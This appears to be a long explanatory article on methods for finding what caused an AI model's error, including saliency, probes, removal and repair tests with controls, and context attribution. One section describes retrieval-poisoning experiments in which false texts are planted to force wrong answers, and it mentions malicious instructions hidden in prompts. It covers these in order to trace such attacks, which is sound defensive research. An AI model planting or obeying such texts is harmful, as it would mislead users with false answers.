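m(a, b) = m(a) · m(b) · m(difficulty)

The marked region consists of the places where the product exceeds a threshold. The product is large only if a place supports both labels and makes the picture harder to classify.

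This is almost the reverse of what Yin and Neubig do. Suppose that a gull's belly contributes 0.8 to each of two labels, while its beak contributes 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other. Leaving difficulty aside, multiplying the two contributions gives 0.64 for the belly and 0.09 for the beak, which shows that the belly made the decision hard. Subtracting them gives 0 for the belly and 0.8 for the beak, which shows that the beak decided between the labels.

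Comparing the wrong output with the right one can help explain an error. If a classifier mistakes one gull for another and the marked region covers most of the visible bird, the photograph may be a faulty feature because it doesn't show the part that distinguishes them. If a distinguishing beak is clearly visible, the classifier is more likely to be at fault.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested the method on the 100 pictures with the highest difficulty scores in each of two datasets, one of birds and one of scenes such as bedrooms and plazas. In a separate test, they showed crowdworkers a marked region and example pictures of five classes, and asked which two classes the region could belong to. The workers chose the same two classes as the method for 51.9% of the regions, compared with 26.3% for random crops of the same size. This is good evidence that the regions look ambiguous to people, but weaker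 evidence that they caused the classifier's uncertainty, because nobody covered them to see whether the uncertainty changed.

A later paper, *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023), adds an explanation closer to the contrastive question. A user asks why a bird is a cardinal and not a summer tanager, and the method searches for regions that support "cardinal" strongly and "summer tanager" weakly. In the paper's example, the main difference is in the head.

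### Right answers with substantial probability

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often the right answer was a serious candidate when a current language model gave a wrong one. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding. The researchers counted an answer as wrong, or *hallucinated*, if it contained none of the accepted names for the right answer.

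These models usually begin with the answer itself, so the first token is the point of commitment. The researchers added up the probabilities of every first token that could start an accepted name:

P_mass = Σ p(v | question)

The sum runs over those tokens v. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and the total for all accepted names was 0.501. But the most probable single token, at 0.312, was "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer. Greedy decoding chose "Mos" because the probability of the right answer was split between several spellings.

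Yeom and colleagues speak of a *commitment failure* if the model answers wrongly although P_mass is at least 0.2. These made up 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Of which the first token was already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9% of wrong answers) |
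| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

The share rises with model size even when the threshold is not 0.2, but the share itself depends on the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 54% with a threshold of 0.1 and 37% with a threshold of 0.4.

The headline range is much less impressive than it looks, because in about 80% of the commitment failures the wrong answer starts with the same token as the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model was considering Adam Smith, since all of that probability may have been for Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Some of these answers may even be correct but in a form missing from the list of accepted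 names.

The last column of the table is better evidence because there the model gave substantial probability to the right answer's first tokens but chose a different token. Even so, a first token can also begin a different answer, as "Saint" does in Saint Petersburg. For answers in full sentences, the paper is inconsistent about P_mass. The main text gives an average of 0.77 for wrong answers at the point of commitment, but an appendix describes it as close to zero throughout.

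The Saint Basil's example is also not typical of large models. When the first token from Qwen2.5 72B was wrong, it was typically 1.65 times as probable as all the possible first tokens of the right answer combined. Grouping tokens by meaning before choosing would have corrected only 1.8% of these cases, and 2.4% of the equivalent cases from Llama 3.1 70B. So in most cases the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and better decoding would not have helped.

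If the probability really does belong to the right answer, the error is less likely to come from an unclear question or a complete lack of knowledge. The right answer should also turn up in repeated samples, since an answer with a probability of 0.2 has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten. But something in the question may still have favoured the wrong answer. For example, naming a city in a question about one of its buildings could make the model more likely to answer with the city itself. Contrastive scores or a change to the question would be needed to test this.

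### Right answers inside the model

The right answer can also be detectable inside a model even when the model's output probabilities favour a different answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, for instance "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2. Filler text follows each assignment, and the prompt ends by asking for KEY1. In a harder task, the prompt assigns several words to the same key and asks for the first. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

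The researchers separated trials in which the model answered with something outside the list from trials in which it chose the wrong word from the list. For the wrong words, they tested whether the right one was still present in the model's internal state. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the right word from a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, on half of the trials and tested it on errors from the other half. The table shows how often the probe found the right word in the final layer of Qwen2.5 3B:

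| Task | 256 filler tokens | 512 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 73.9% | 39.0% |
| One key with several words | 35.4% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues emphasise the highest figure, but on the harder task with more filler, the probe failed on seven errors out of eight. All four figures are still well above 2%. The probe did no better than guessing in the first layer, which has not yet combined information from different parts of the prompt, so it was not simply exploiting a pattern in the list of words.

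A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could have used it. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers for this task specifically, while the model's own output layer has to work for every kind of text.

Filler in the prompt can contribute to an error even when the prompt contains the right word and the model has registered it. In the main experiments, the filler repeated the competing word 12 times. Karim and colleagues also built pairs of prompts with the same keys and words in the same positions, one with random filler and one with the repeated competitor. They studied the pairs in which replacing the random filler with the repeated competitor changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

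On the task with two keys, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy also fell with distance, from 99.9% with 128 filler tokens to 10.7% with 256. When the researchers restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, its score on prompts with 1,024 filler tokens rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. They also designed controls with irrelevant or false reminders, but they report results only for the true reminders.

The model is partly responsible for the error, because Gemma 2 2B answered 99.5% of the prompts correctly on the same task with 256 filler tokens. In a search error, the model scores the right output above the wrong one, so the input is not the cause. A probe cannot rule out the input in this way, because the right word can be present in the model while a distracting input still makes the model output the wrong one.

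## Removing a suspected input to see whether it caused the error

In a *removal test*, one deletes an input feature or sets it to zero, then generates the output again. Unlike probes and contrastive scores, this changes the input. For the cyclist, one would remove the five descriptions, keep the encoding and the humorous style, and see whether "a bike on a bike" disappears. In June 2021, Li and Harrison developed this into a general procedure called error causal inference and tried it on 3M.

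### Eight versions of each caption

Each of 3M's three inputs can be present or set to zero, which makes eight combinations. Li and Harrison generate a caption from each one and calculate its BLEU-1 score:

| Score | Inputs kept | Inputs set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| a | style, descriptions, encoding | none |
| b | style, encoding | descriptions |
| c | style, descriptions | encoding |
| d | descriptions, encoding | style |
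| e | style | descriptions, encoding |
| f | descriptions | style, encoding |
| g | encoding | style, descriptions |
| h | none | all three |

Four hypotheses connect the scores to a diagnosis:

1. If removing a feature leaves the output unchanged, that feature did not cause the output.
2. If removing a feature leaves the score unchanged or lowers it, that feature is probably irrelevant to the error.
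3. If removing all features leaves the output unchanged, the error comes from a bias in the model or the dataset.
4. If there is no such bias, and no removal that keeps a particular feature raises the score, that feature caused the error.

In practice, Li and Harrison diagnose bias if a = h. Otherwise they blame an input if its inequality holds:

| Blamed input | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Style | a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ e |
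| Descriptions | a ≥ c ≥ d ≥ f |
| Encoding | a ≥ b ≥ d ≥ g |

This reasoning by elimination can work when one input does harm and the others help. Suppose a caption scores 0.30. Removing the descriptions raises the score to 0.45, while removing the encoding lowers it to 0.25, removing the style lowers it to 0.24, and removing both the encoding and the style lowers it to 0.20. The inequalities for style and encoding fail because b is greater than a. The inequality for the descriptions holds, which correctly identifies them as the harmful input.

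Li and Harrison put 74 of the 4,982 captions below the median down to bias and examined the other 4,908:

| Diagnosis | Captions | Share of 4,908 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 1,041 | 21% |
| Descriptions | 378 | 8% |
| Encoding | 300 | 6% |
| No single input | at least 3,189 | at least 65% |

The last row is a minimum because Li and Harrison tested the descriptions and the encoding side by side, so one caption could count for both. The 74 cases of bias are also uncertain, because two different captions both score zero if neither shares any words with the references. *a* can therefore equal *h* even if the inputs changed the caption completely.

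In their later paper, Li and Harrison report 1,989 single-input errors for 3M's 4,982 captions and 4,164 for 2MT's 4,988. From these totals, they conclude that most of 3M's bad captions are fusion errors. But the removal procedure classifies a caption as a fusion error whenever none of the three inequalities holds, without directly detecting a failure in fusion.

### A rule that can blame every input at once

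The rule never asks whether removing the blamed input helps. Take a caption with the scores a = 0.30, b = 0.26, c = 0.25, d = 0.24 and e = f = g = 0.20. Every removal makes the caption worse, so all three inputs are useful. Yet all three inequalities hold:

| Blamed input | Inequality with these scores |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.30 ≥ 0.26 ≥ 0.25 ≥ 0.20 |
| Descriptions | 0.30 ≥ 0.25 ≥ 0.24 ≥ 0.20 |
| Encoding | 0.30 ≥ 0.26 ≥ 0.24 ≥ 0.20 |

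All three inputs are probably irrelevant to the error under hypothesis 2, but each of them caused it under hypothesis 4. Li and Harrison test for style first, because 3M uses the style to refine the other two inputs, and they test for the others only in the remaining captions. The diagnosis is therefore "style", although removing the style lowers the score more than removing either of the other inputs.

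The flaw is in hypothesis 2. Under hypothesis 1, if a caption stays exactly the same without the descriptions and the encoding, it is reasonable to suspect the style. But Li and Harrison note that this strict condition often identifies very few features or none, so in hypothesis 2 they relaxed "unchanged" to "unchanged or worse". If a caption gets worse without an input, it depends on that input, but this doesn't show whether another input is faulty.

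The printed inequalities also compare b, c and d with one another, which the hypotheses do not require. Suppose again that every removal lowers the score, and that removing two inputs always lowers it more than removing one. The diagnosis then depends only on the order of b, c and d. Of the six possible orders, three lead to "style", one to "descriptions", one to both "descriptions" and "encoding", and one to no input at all. The diagnosis is "style" whenever removing the descriptions lowers the score no more than removing the encoding does (b ≥ c), even though this comparison has nothing to do with the style.

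The large number of style errors may come from poorly learned styles, as Li and Harrison suspect, but a rule that favours style would produce the same pattern. Li and Harrison publish the totals without the eight scores for each caption, so readers cannot work out how many of the 1,041 captions resemble the example. They also used the rule's diagnoses as the correct answers when they measured the accuracy of their decision tree, which favours style for different reasons.

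Li and Harrison don't require an improvement because removing a faulty input may not help if another fault keeps the score low. For example, the encoding and a description might both wrongly suggest a motorcycle. But in that case, removing both should help. A better rule would be to blame an input only if at least one removal that includes it raises the score. In the example with a = 0.30, no removal raises the score, so under this rule, none of the inputs would be at fault. Li and Harrison later found that removing or replacing the blamed input could usually improve the caption, but they don't use this check to assign the blame.

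### Why a zeroed input is an abnormal input

3M was trained only on examples that had a style, descriptions and a picture, so it processes 2,048 zeros as another picture encoding, not as a sign that the picture is missing. No ordinary photograph would produce that encoding. If the caption gets worse, the drop may come partly from the unusual input and partly from the lost information. This makes the flaw in the rule more serious, because unusual inputs tend to lower the score, and the rule is most likely to identify a useful input as the cause of the error when every removal lowers the score.

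Masking part of an image can itself cause a classifier to make errors. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes convolutional networks that choose the wrong class no matter which small part of a picture is masked. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network whose wrong answers include "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of masked squares.

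One can replace a feature with something more normal than zeros. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists several options. In the table, f is the model, x_S stands for the features one keeps, and E is an average over many replacements X:

| Replacement | Formula | Example for the cyclist's encoding | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | f(x_S, 0) | 2,048 zeros | No photograph looks like this |
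| A default value r | f(x_S, r) | The average encoding of all training pictures | An average may also resemble no real picture |
| Samples from all the data | E[f(x_S, X)], X from p(X) | Encodings of random photographs | A beach contradicts a description of a bicycle |
| Samples that fit the other inputs | E[f(x_S, X)], X from p(X given x_S) | Encodings of other cyclists | They may contain the same information |

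The last option produces the most normal inputs, but it can hide a feature's influence. If the descriptions reveal nearly everything in the encoding, the replacements will be very similar to the original and the caption will hardly change.

One could replace the descriptions with neutral text such as "a photograph", though the captioner might copy that too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests blurring parts of a picture or having another program fill them in. Both methods involve choices that can affect the result. Filling a region with its average colour may not remove the information, because the region's outline can still reveal it.

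Another option is to adapt the model. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes training a second model to match the original's predictions when some features are missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead corrects the original model's outputs for the bias that missing features cause. It measures this bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with features removed at random.

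Li and Harrison also retrained their captioner leaving out one input at a time, which avoids abnormal inputs. Without the descriptions, the average BLEU-1 score was 42.4, slightly below the full model's. The difference measures how useful the descriptions are across the dataset, but it cannot explain a particular bad caption, because the retrained captioner is a different model and may make different mistakes.

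### Deleting parts of a prompt at random

Removal is easier when the inputs are documents retrieved for a language model, because prompts vary in length and one with a document missing usually looks normal. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of inputs to keep or remove, which grows from eight for three inputs to about 10¹⁵ for 50 documents.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, solve this by testing a small random selection of combinations:

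1. Split the documents into parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of parts, keeping each with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would give its original answer with what is left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the parts present.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ w₀ + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

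Here v_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is not, and the weight w_i is that part's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of the paper's examples, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the influence of 98 sentences.

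To evaluate the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives on three datasets and two models. Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every sentence. Attention weights performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

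ContextCite finds what led to an answer, whether or not it supports the answer. If a model misreads a correct sentence, that sentence should get a high score. A high score therefore does not show that a document is faulty, and someone still has to read the document to check. The method also does not show what the model would have answered without the document, because it only recalculates the probability of the existing answer.

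Even deleting a document can have side effects if the documents are numbered. When deleting document 2 turns document 3 into document 2, an answer that cites document 3 becomes less probable, although no relevant evidence is gone. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) avoids this by keeping each document's label fixed.

### Why deleting one document at a time can fail

Suppose two documents contain the same false date. The model gives the wrong answer with a probability of 0.90 if it has both documents, 0.88 if it has only one, and 0.02 if it has neither. Deleting one document lowers the log-odds by only 0.2, so leave-one-out underestimates the influence of both, as it does with overlapping phrases in a question. Random deletion also tests cases where one document is already gone, and deleting the other then lowers the log-odds by 5.9. ContextCite would give each document a weight of about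 3.0, the average of the two effects, before the penalty reduces it.

Such overlap occurs with real evidence too. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed supporting passages from questions that require several pieces of information. Removing two passages did far more harm than removing either one alone. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes a similar problem in long documents, where the same fact can appear on several pages, so masking one passage may leave another copy.

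### Tracing wrong answers to planted documents

Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved texts included a joke from Reddit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such texts in long prompts. The method divides the texts into groups, scores each group's influence on the answer, and drops the groups with the lowest scores. It then splits the remaining groups in half and repeats until each contains a single text. To score a group, it combines several measures, including leave-one-out, Shapley values and the probability of the answer when the group is the model's only context.

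To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted five false texts per question in a database, each written to produce a particular wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B received the 50 texts that best matched the question. The table shows what share of the texts that each method picked out were planted ones, for three question datasets:

| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds (NQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
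| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 32.5 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 83% | 74% | 74% | 179.5 |
| Shapley values | 82% | 75% | 71% | 152.2 |
| Each text alone | 87% | 77% | 75% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason as in the example with the two dates. After one false text is removed, four others can still produce the wrong answer. TracLLM did best, but giving the model each text alone was nearly as good and 80 times as fast.

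The test's design favors that simple method, since each planted text can generally cause the wrong answer by itself. The method would miss an error that requires two texts. For example, suppose one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither alone is enough to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. If either statement is false, the conclusion may be false too, and only a method that considers the texts together can trace the error.

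Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, point out that the retrieved documents may not be the only dangerous ones. If a search returns five documents and the developers delete the false ones among them, false documents ranked sixth to tenth can take their place. Their method, RAGOrigin, starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. Rank the texts in the database by their similarity to the question.
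2. Have the model answer the question from the first five texts, then from the next five, and so on.
3. Stop when at least half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer.
4. Score each text examined so far by its similarity to the question, by how well it predicts the wording of the question, and by how probable it makes the wrong answer when it is the only context.
5. Average the three scores and divide the texts into two clusters. The cluster with the higher scores contains the suspects.

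Zhang and colleagues tested this with 15 kinds of attack on seven datasets. The method assumes that someone planted false texts. Its last step always produces two clusters, so it would flag some texts even if no text had caused the error. Two of the three scores also measure relevance to the question, and a correct document can be relevant too.

Planted texts are unusually easy to trace because they supply an answer that the model would hardly ever give without them, whereas ordinary errors seldom have such a clear source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked malicious instructions hidden in a prompt as its most influential part more than 95% of the time.

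### Ordinary wrong answers

In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) applied removal tests to errors that nobody had planted. Qwen3 4B answered questions that require facts from several passages. Du took 1,190 wrong answers, deleted passages that a program had judged not to support the correct answer, and had the model answer again. One question asked which of two films came out first. The model wrongly named *Docteur Françoise Gailland*, but switched to the correct answer, *Golden Legs*, after the deletion.

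Deleting the passages corrected 162 of the 1,190 answers, or 13.6%. Some of these may have changed only because the prompt became shorter, by about 450 tokens on average. In a separate sample of 636 errors, Du compared deleting the passages to replacing them with unrelated text of the same length. The correction rate was 10.1 percentage points higher with deletion, so the content of the passages seems to have misled the model in some cases. If Du deleted several passages at once, the test does not show which one was responsible.

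Du's results also support Li and Harrison's point that a second fault can hide the effect of removing an input. Deleting irrelevant passages corrected 18.5% of the errors when the model already had all the necessary evidence, but only 8.8% when some was missing. In 89 of the 600 cases with missing evidence, neither deleting the irrelevant passages nor adding the missing ones was enough, but doing both produced the right answer.

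Most errors (64.6%) remained after every change. They may come from the model, from the question or from a passage that the program did not mark for deletion. Du also counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted answer exactly after minor clean-up, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers in different words.

A passage that causes an error in one model may be harmless to another. On a common set of 600 questions, deletion corrected 12.8% of Qwen's errors, 10.9% of Llama's, 8.5% of Gemma's and 2.4% of Mistral's.

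### Answers that the model also knows from memory

If a model gives the same wrong answer after a document is deleted, the deletion doesn't show whether the document caused the original error. The model may have relied on its training both times, or it may have taken the answer from the document the first time and relied on its training only after the deletion.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a different test in *Cited but Unused* to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They replaced a value in the passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the answer changed to the false value, it came from the passages, and if it stayed the same, it came from memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory.

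Abbas and colleagues then tested whether deletion could tell the two groups apart. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, leave-one-out ranked the pair correctly in 54% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5 7B, did so in 51%, no better than guessing. They argue that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas a false value forces the model to answer from either memory or the passage. Most of these were answers to ordinary factual questions, not known errors, but the same problem would arise with a common misconception that appears both in a document and in the training data.

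Changing a value can also create an abnormal input. Qwen2.5 7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the original, but 16.3% of the time when the gap was 120 to 200 years, presumably because the passage had become hard to believe. In about a quarter of its answers, the larger Qwen2.5 14B flagged the change by giving both years and stating that the source seemed wrong.

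The replacement also has to be complete. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Their test then wrongly counted such answers as coming from memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

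## Repairing a suspected input, with controls

A *repair test* replaces a suspected feature with a correct one and generates the output again. For the cyclist, this would mean changing "a bike on a bike" to "a man on a bike" while keeping the other four descriptions, the encoding and the humorous style the same.

If the caption is correct after the repair, this is stronger evidence that the description caused the error than a successful removal would be. Removing a feature takes away its good content along with the bad and can leave an input unlike anything in the training data, whereas after a repair the captioner still receives five ordinary descriptions. A repair can also reveal that something was missing. If no description mentions the helmet, deleting descriptions won't put a helmet into the caption, but adding a mention of it might. Repair is also a stricter test of the diagnosis, because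 the caption must become correct and not just lose a mistake.

Even so, a cure doesn't prove the diagnosis. A good description may help the captioner make up for a bad encoding, or the caption may improve by luck. *Control changes* help to rule this out. They are comparable changes that should not cure the error if the diagnosis is right:

| Change | Result if the description caused the error | What a different result would suggest |
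|---|---|---|
| None; generate the caption again | The doubled bike stays | The error comes and goes by chance |
| "a clear blue sky" becomes "a cloudless sky" | The doubled bike stays | Almost any change removes the error |
| "a bike on a bike" becomes "a bike on a boat" | The doubled bike goes, but the caption is still wrong | The caption does not need a correct description |

3M's beam search always returns the same caption for the same input, so regenerating the caption from an unchanged input would add no information. This control is essential for systems that sample their outputs.

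### How Li and Harrison tested their diagnoses

Li and Harrison tried to improve each caption by changing the feature that their removal procedure had blamed. They made several changes per caption, kept the best BLEU-1 score, and counted the diagnosis as correct if that score was higher than the original one:

| Blamed feature | Captions | Changes | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1,041 | Five styles that 3M had learned well; no style | 89.4% |
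| Descriptions | 378 | Correct descriptions; no descriptions | 79.7% |
| Encoding | 300 | Correct descriptions with no encoding; no encoding | 76.9% |

They consider these figures conservative, because they tried only a few improvements and had no better encoding to substitute. But the figures may be too high, because they counted any rise in the score, even if the original mistake was still there, and a caption whose error was blamed on style had up to six chances to improve.

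Suppose the style has nothing to do with an error, and each change of style has a 31% chance of raising the score by luck. If the six attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁶ ≈ 0.89

This is about the share that Li and Harrison report for style.

Nobody has measured the real chance for a single attempt, but 31% is plausible because all the captions started with low scores. If a new caption's score were unrelated to the old one's, the new caption would score higher than a randomly chosen below-median caption 75% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because both captions describe the same picture and the references are in the original style, which puts captions in other styles at a disadvantage.

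The six attempts are probably not independent either. If a picture has unusual references, all six new captions may score badly. If the attempts always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance of an improvement would stay at 31%. The more correlated the attempts are, the higher each one's chance of success would have to be for the overall chance to reach 89%.

Luck explains the other two results less easily. If each attempt had a 31% chance of success, the chance that at least one of two attempts would succeed is only 52%. To reach the reported figures, each attempt would need a success rate of about 55% for the descriptions and 52% for the encoding.

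The result for the encoding has a different problem because one of its two changes both removes the encoding and puts in correct descriptions, so the better descriptions may explain any improvement in the caption. To separate the two effects, one could put in the correct descriptions but keep the encoding, and compare the scores.

Making the same changes to captions with a different diagnosis would have provided a control for all three results. If changing the style also improved about 89% of the captions blamed on the descriptions, the diagnosis "style" would carry no information. If it improved only 40% of them, the 89% would support the diagnosis. Li and Harrison had the captions and the program for this comparison, but report only the changes that match each diagnosis.

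### Correcting each part of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, avoided several of these problems by testing repairs on good captions as well as bad ones. Their captioning system has three components:

- The *visual detector* looks for 1,000 common words in a picture and gives each word a score.
- The *language model* writes the 500 likeliest captions based on these words, without access to the picture.
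- The *reranker* compares the captions with the picture and picks the best one.

The components pass words and sentences to one another, so people can read and correct what each produces. Nushi and colleagues had crowdworkers do this for 1,000 photographs. The workers added and removed objects and activities in the detector's output. They marked the language model's captions that made no sense or were not fluent, and the researchers removed these. They also picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each repair, the rest of the system ran as usual, and workers rated the final caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5.

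| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Captions selected for low ratings would tend to do better the second time even without a repair. This sample includes all the captions, so that effect cannot explain the gains. The researchers also did not pick the best result from several attempts.

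The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But the reranker comes last, so correcting it can make up for faults in the other two components. For example, a person choosing among ten captions can avoid one that mentions an object missing from the photograph. The gain from correcting a component therefore shows where an improvement would help most, which may not be where the error began. Even a perfect reranker could not have fixed everything, because for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

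The complete set of corrections and ratings cost up to $1,850, about half of it for the language model, which improved the captions least.

### When several components share the blame

The system captioned one photograph "a blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses this case to show how hard it can be to blame a single component. The detector reported a blender with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model turned the word into an implausible sentence, which it ranked only 108th out of 500. The reranker then picked that sentence despite the low score for "blender".

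A better output from any one of the three might have prevented the caption. Someone who repaired only the detector could conclude that the detector caused the error, and someone who repaired only the reranker could conclude the same about the reranker. Faults can also be related in the opposite way, so that each is enough to cause the error by itself:

| How faults A and B are related | Repair A | Repair B | Repair both |
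|---|---|---|---|
| The error needs both faults | Error goes | Error goes | Error goes |
| Either fault is enough | Error stays | Error stays | Error goes |

In the second case, repairing each fault on its own makes both look harmless, as with the two documents that contained the same false date. Telling the cases apart requires testing each repair alone and both together.

Averages can hide such relationships. The separate gains for the three components add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting all three together. This can happen even if the components don't fail independently. When an error needs two faults to occur, the separate gains add up to more than the joint gain, and when either fault is enough, they add up to less. The two patterns may largely cancel out over 1,000 photographs.

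### Repairs that make the output worse

A correct repair can even make the output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector listed "teddy", "computer", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", and the caption was "a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". There was no computer in the picture, so Nushi and colleagues removed "computer" from the list. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, but there was no person in the picture.

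Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigns a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it adds a person to wear them. Besides removing "computer", the repair also raised the scores of the remaining words to 1.0, including "glasses", which had been at 0.63. Kästner and colleagues suspect that this greater emphasis on the glasses led to the new mistake. Removing "computer" without changing the other scores would have tested their explanation.

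The same problem shows up in the averages. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Even when given a correct activity, the language model sometimes produced nonsensical captions such as "a woman holding an office".

A failed repair therefore does not show that the feature was correct. The detector's list was faulty, because it contained a computer that was not in the picture, but correcting the list did not produce a correct caption. A component may also have learned to compensate for frequent mistakes in its input, in which case correcting them can spoil outputs that used to be right. Nushi and colleagues found that some repairs slightly lowered the ratings of captions that had been satisfactory. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) similarly requires that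 repairs to AI agents fix failed runs without breaking successful ones, which means testing the repairs on correct outputs too.

### Replacing a false statement with another false statement

A false statement early in a language model's answer may lead to more of them. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output*. They corrected the first false statement in each answer using forced decoding, which Strobelt and colleagues used on translations, and they added controls.

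The researchers asked three models 200 questions about obscure facts. In 128 of the 600 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. They dropped 17 of these answers because the model hedged or refused, which left 111. Of these, 72 came from ALLaM-2-7B, 21 from Qwen3.6-27B and 18 from GPT-OSS-120B.

One question asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The correct answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but GPT-OSS-120B named another engineer and went on to give him an employer and a city where he demonstrated the lamp. For each such answer, there were four conditions:

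| Condition | What the model received | Arc-lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| A, original | The question | The model's own wrong name |
| B, correct fact | The question and the answer up to the mistake, followed by the correct fact | "Ichisuke Fujioka" |
| C, question alone | A request to answer the question in one sentence | No name supplied |
| D, different wrong fact | The same as in B, but with a new falsehood | "Shoichi Tanaka" |

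Two annotators, who did not know which condition an answer came from, counted only the false or unsupported claims that came after the replaced fact. An answer in condition D could therefore count as free of later errors even though it contained the wrong name.

Before scoring, Sadi and colleagues fixed three hypotheses:

- **H1:** The correct fact lowers the share of answers with later errors by at least 20 percentage points.
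- **H2:** When the correct fact removes all later errors, the model also answers the question correctly on its own. This would suggest that it knew the fact but had committed itself to a mistake.
- **H3:** The correct fact leads to fewer later errors than a different wrong fact.

H1 held. Among the 106 answers the model did not refuse to continue, the share with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The continuations were about as long as before, so the model did not avoid errors by writing less.

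The other two hypotheses failed. The correct fact removed all later errors in 50 answers, but when the questions were asked separately, the models answered only one of those 50 correctly, and only two of all 111. The different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one. Of the 97 answers that the models continued in both conditions, 54.6% were free of later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one.

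That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), but this does not prove that the two replacements are equally good. In 13 cases only the correct fact led to an error-free continuation, and in 19 cases only the wrong one did. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 points in favor of the correct fact to 18 points in favor of the wrong one, so a large benefit from the correct fact is unlikely for the sample as a whole. For Qwen3.6-27B, later errors appeared in 3 of 14 answers with the correct fact and 7 of 14 with the wrong one, but these numbers are too small to establish whether the correct fact helps that model.

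Without condition D, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the statement's falsity caused the later errors. The drop of 44 points was more than twice the threshold, and the repair supplied exactly what was missing. The control shows that changing the statement mattered, apparently whether or not the change made it true.

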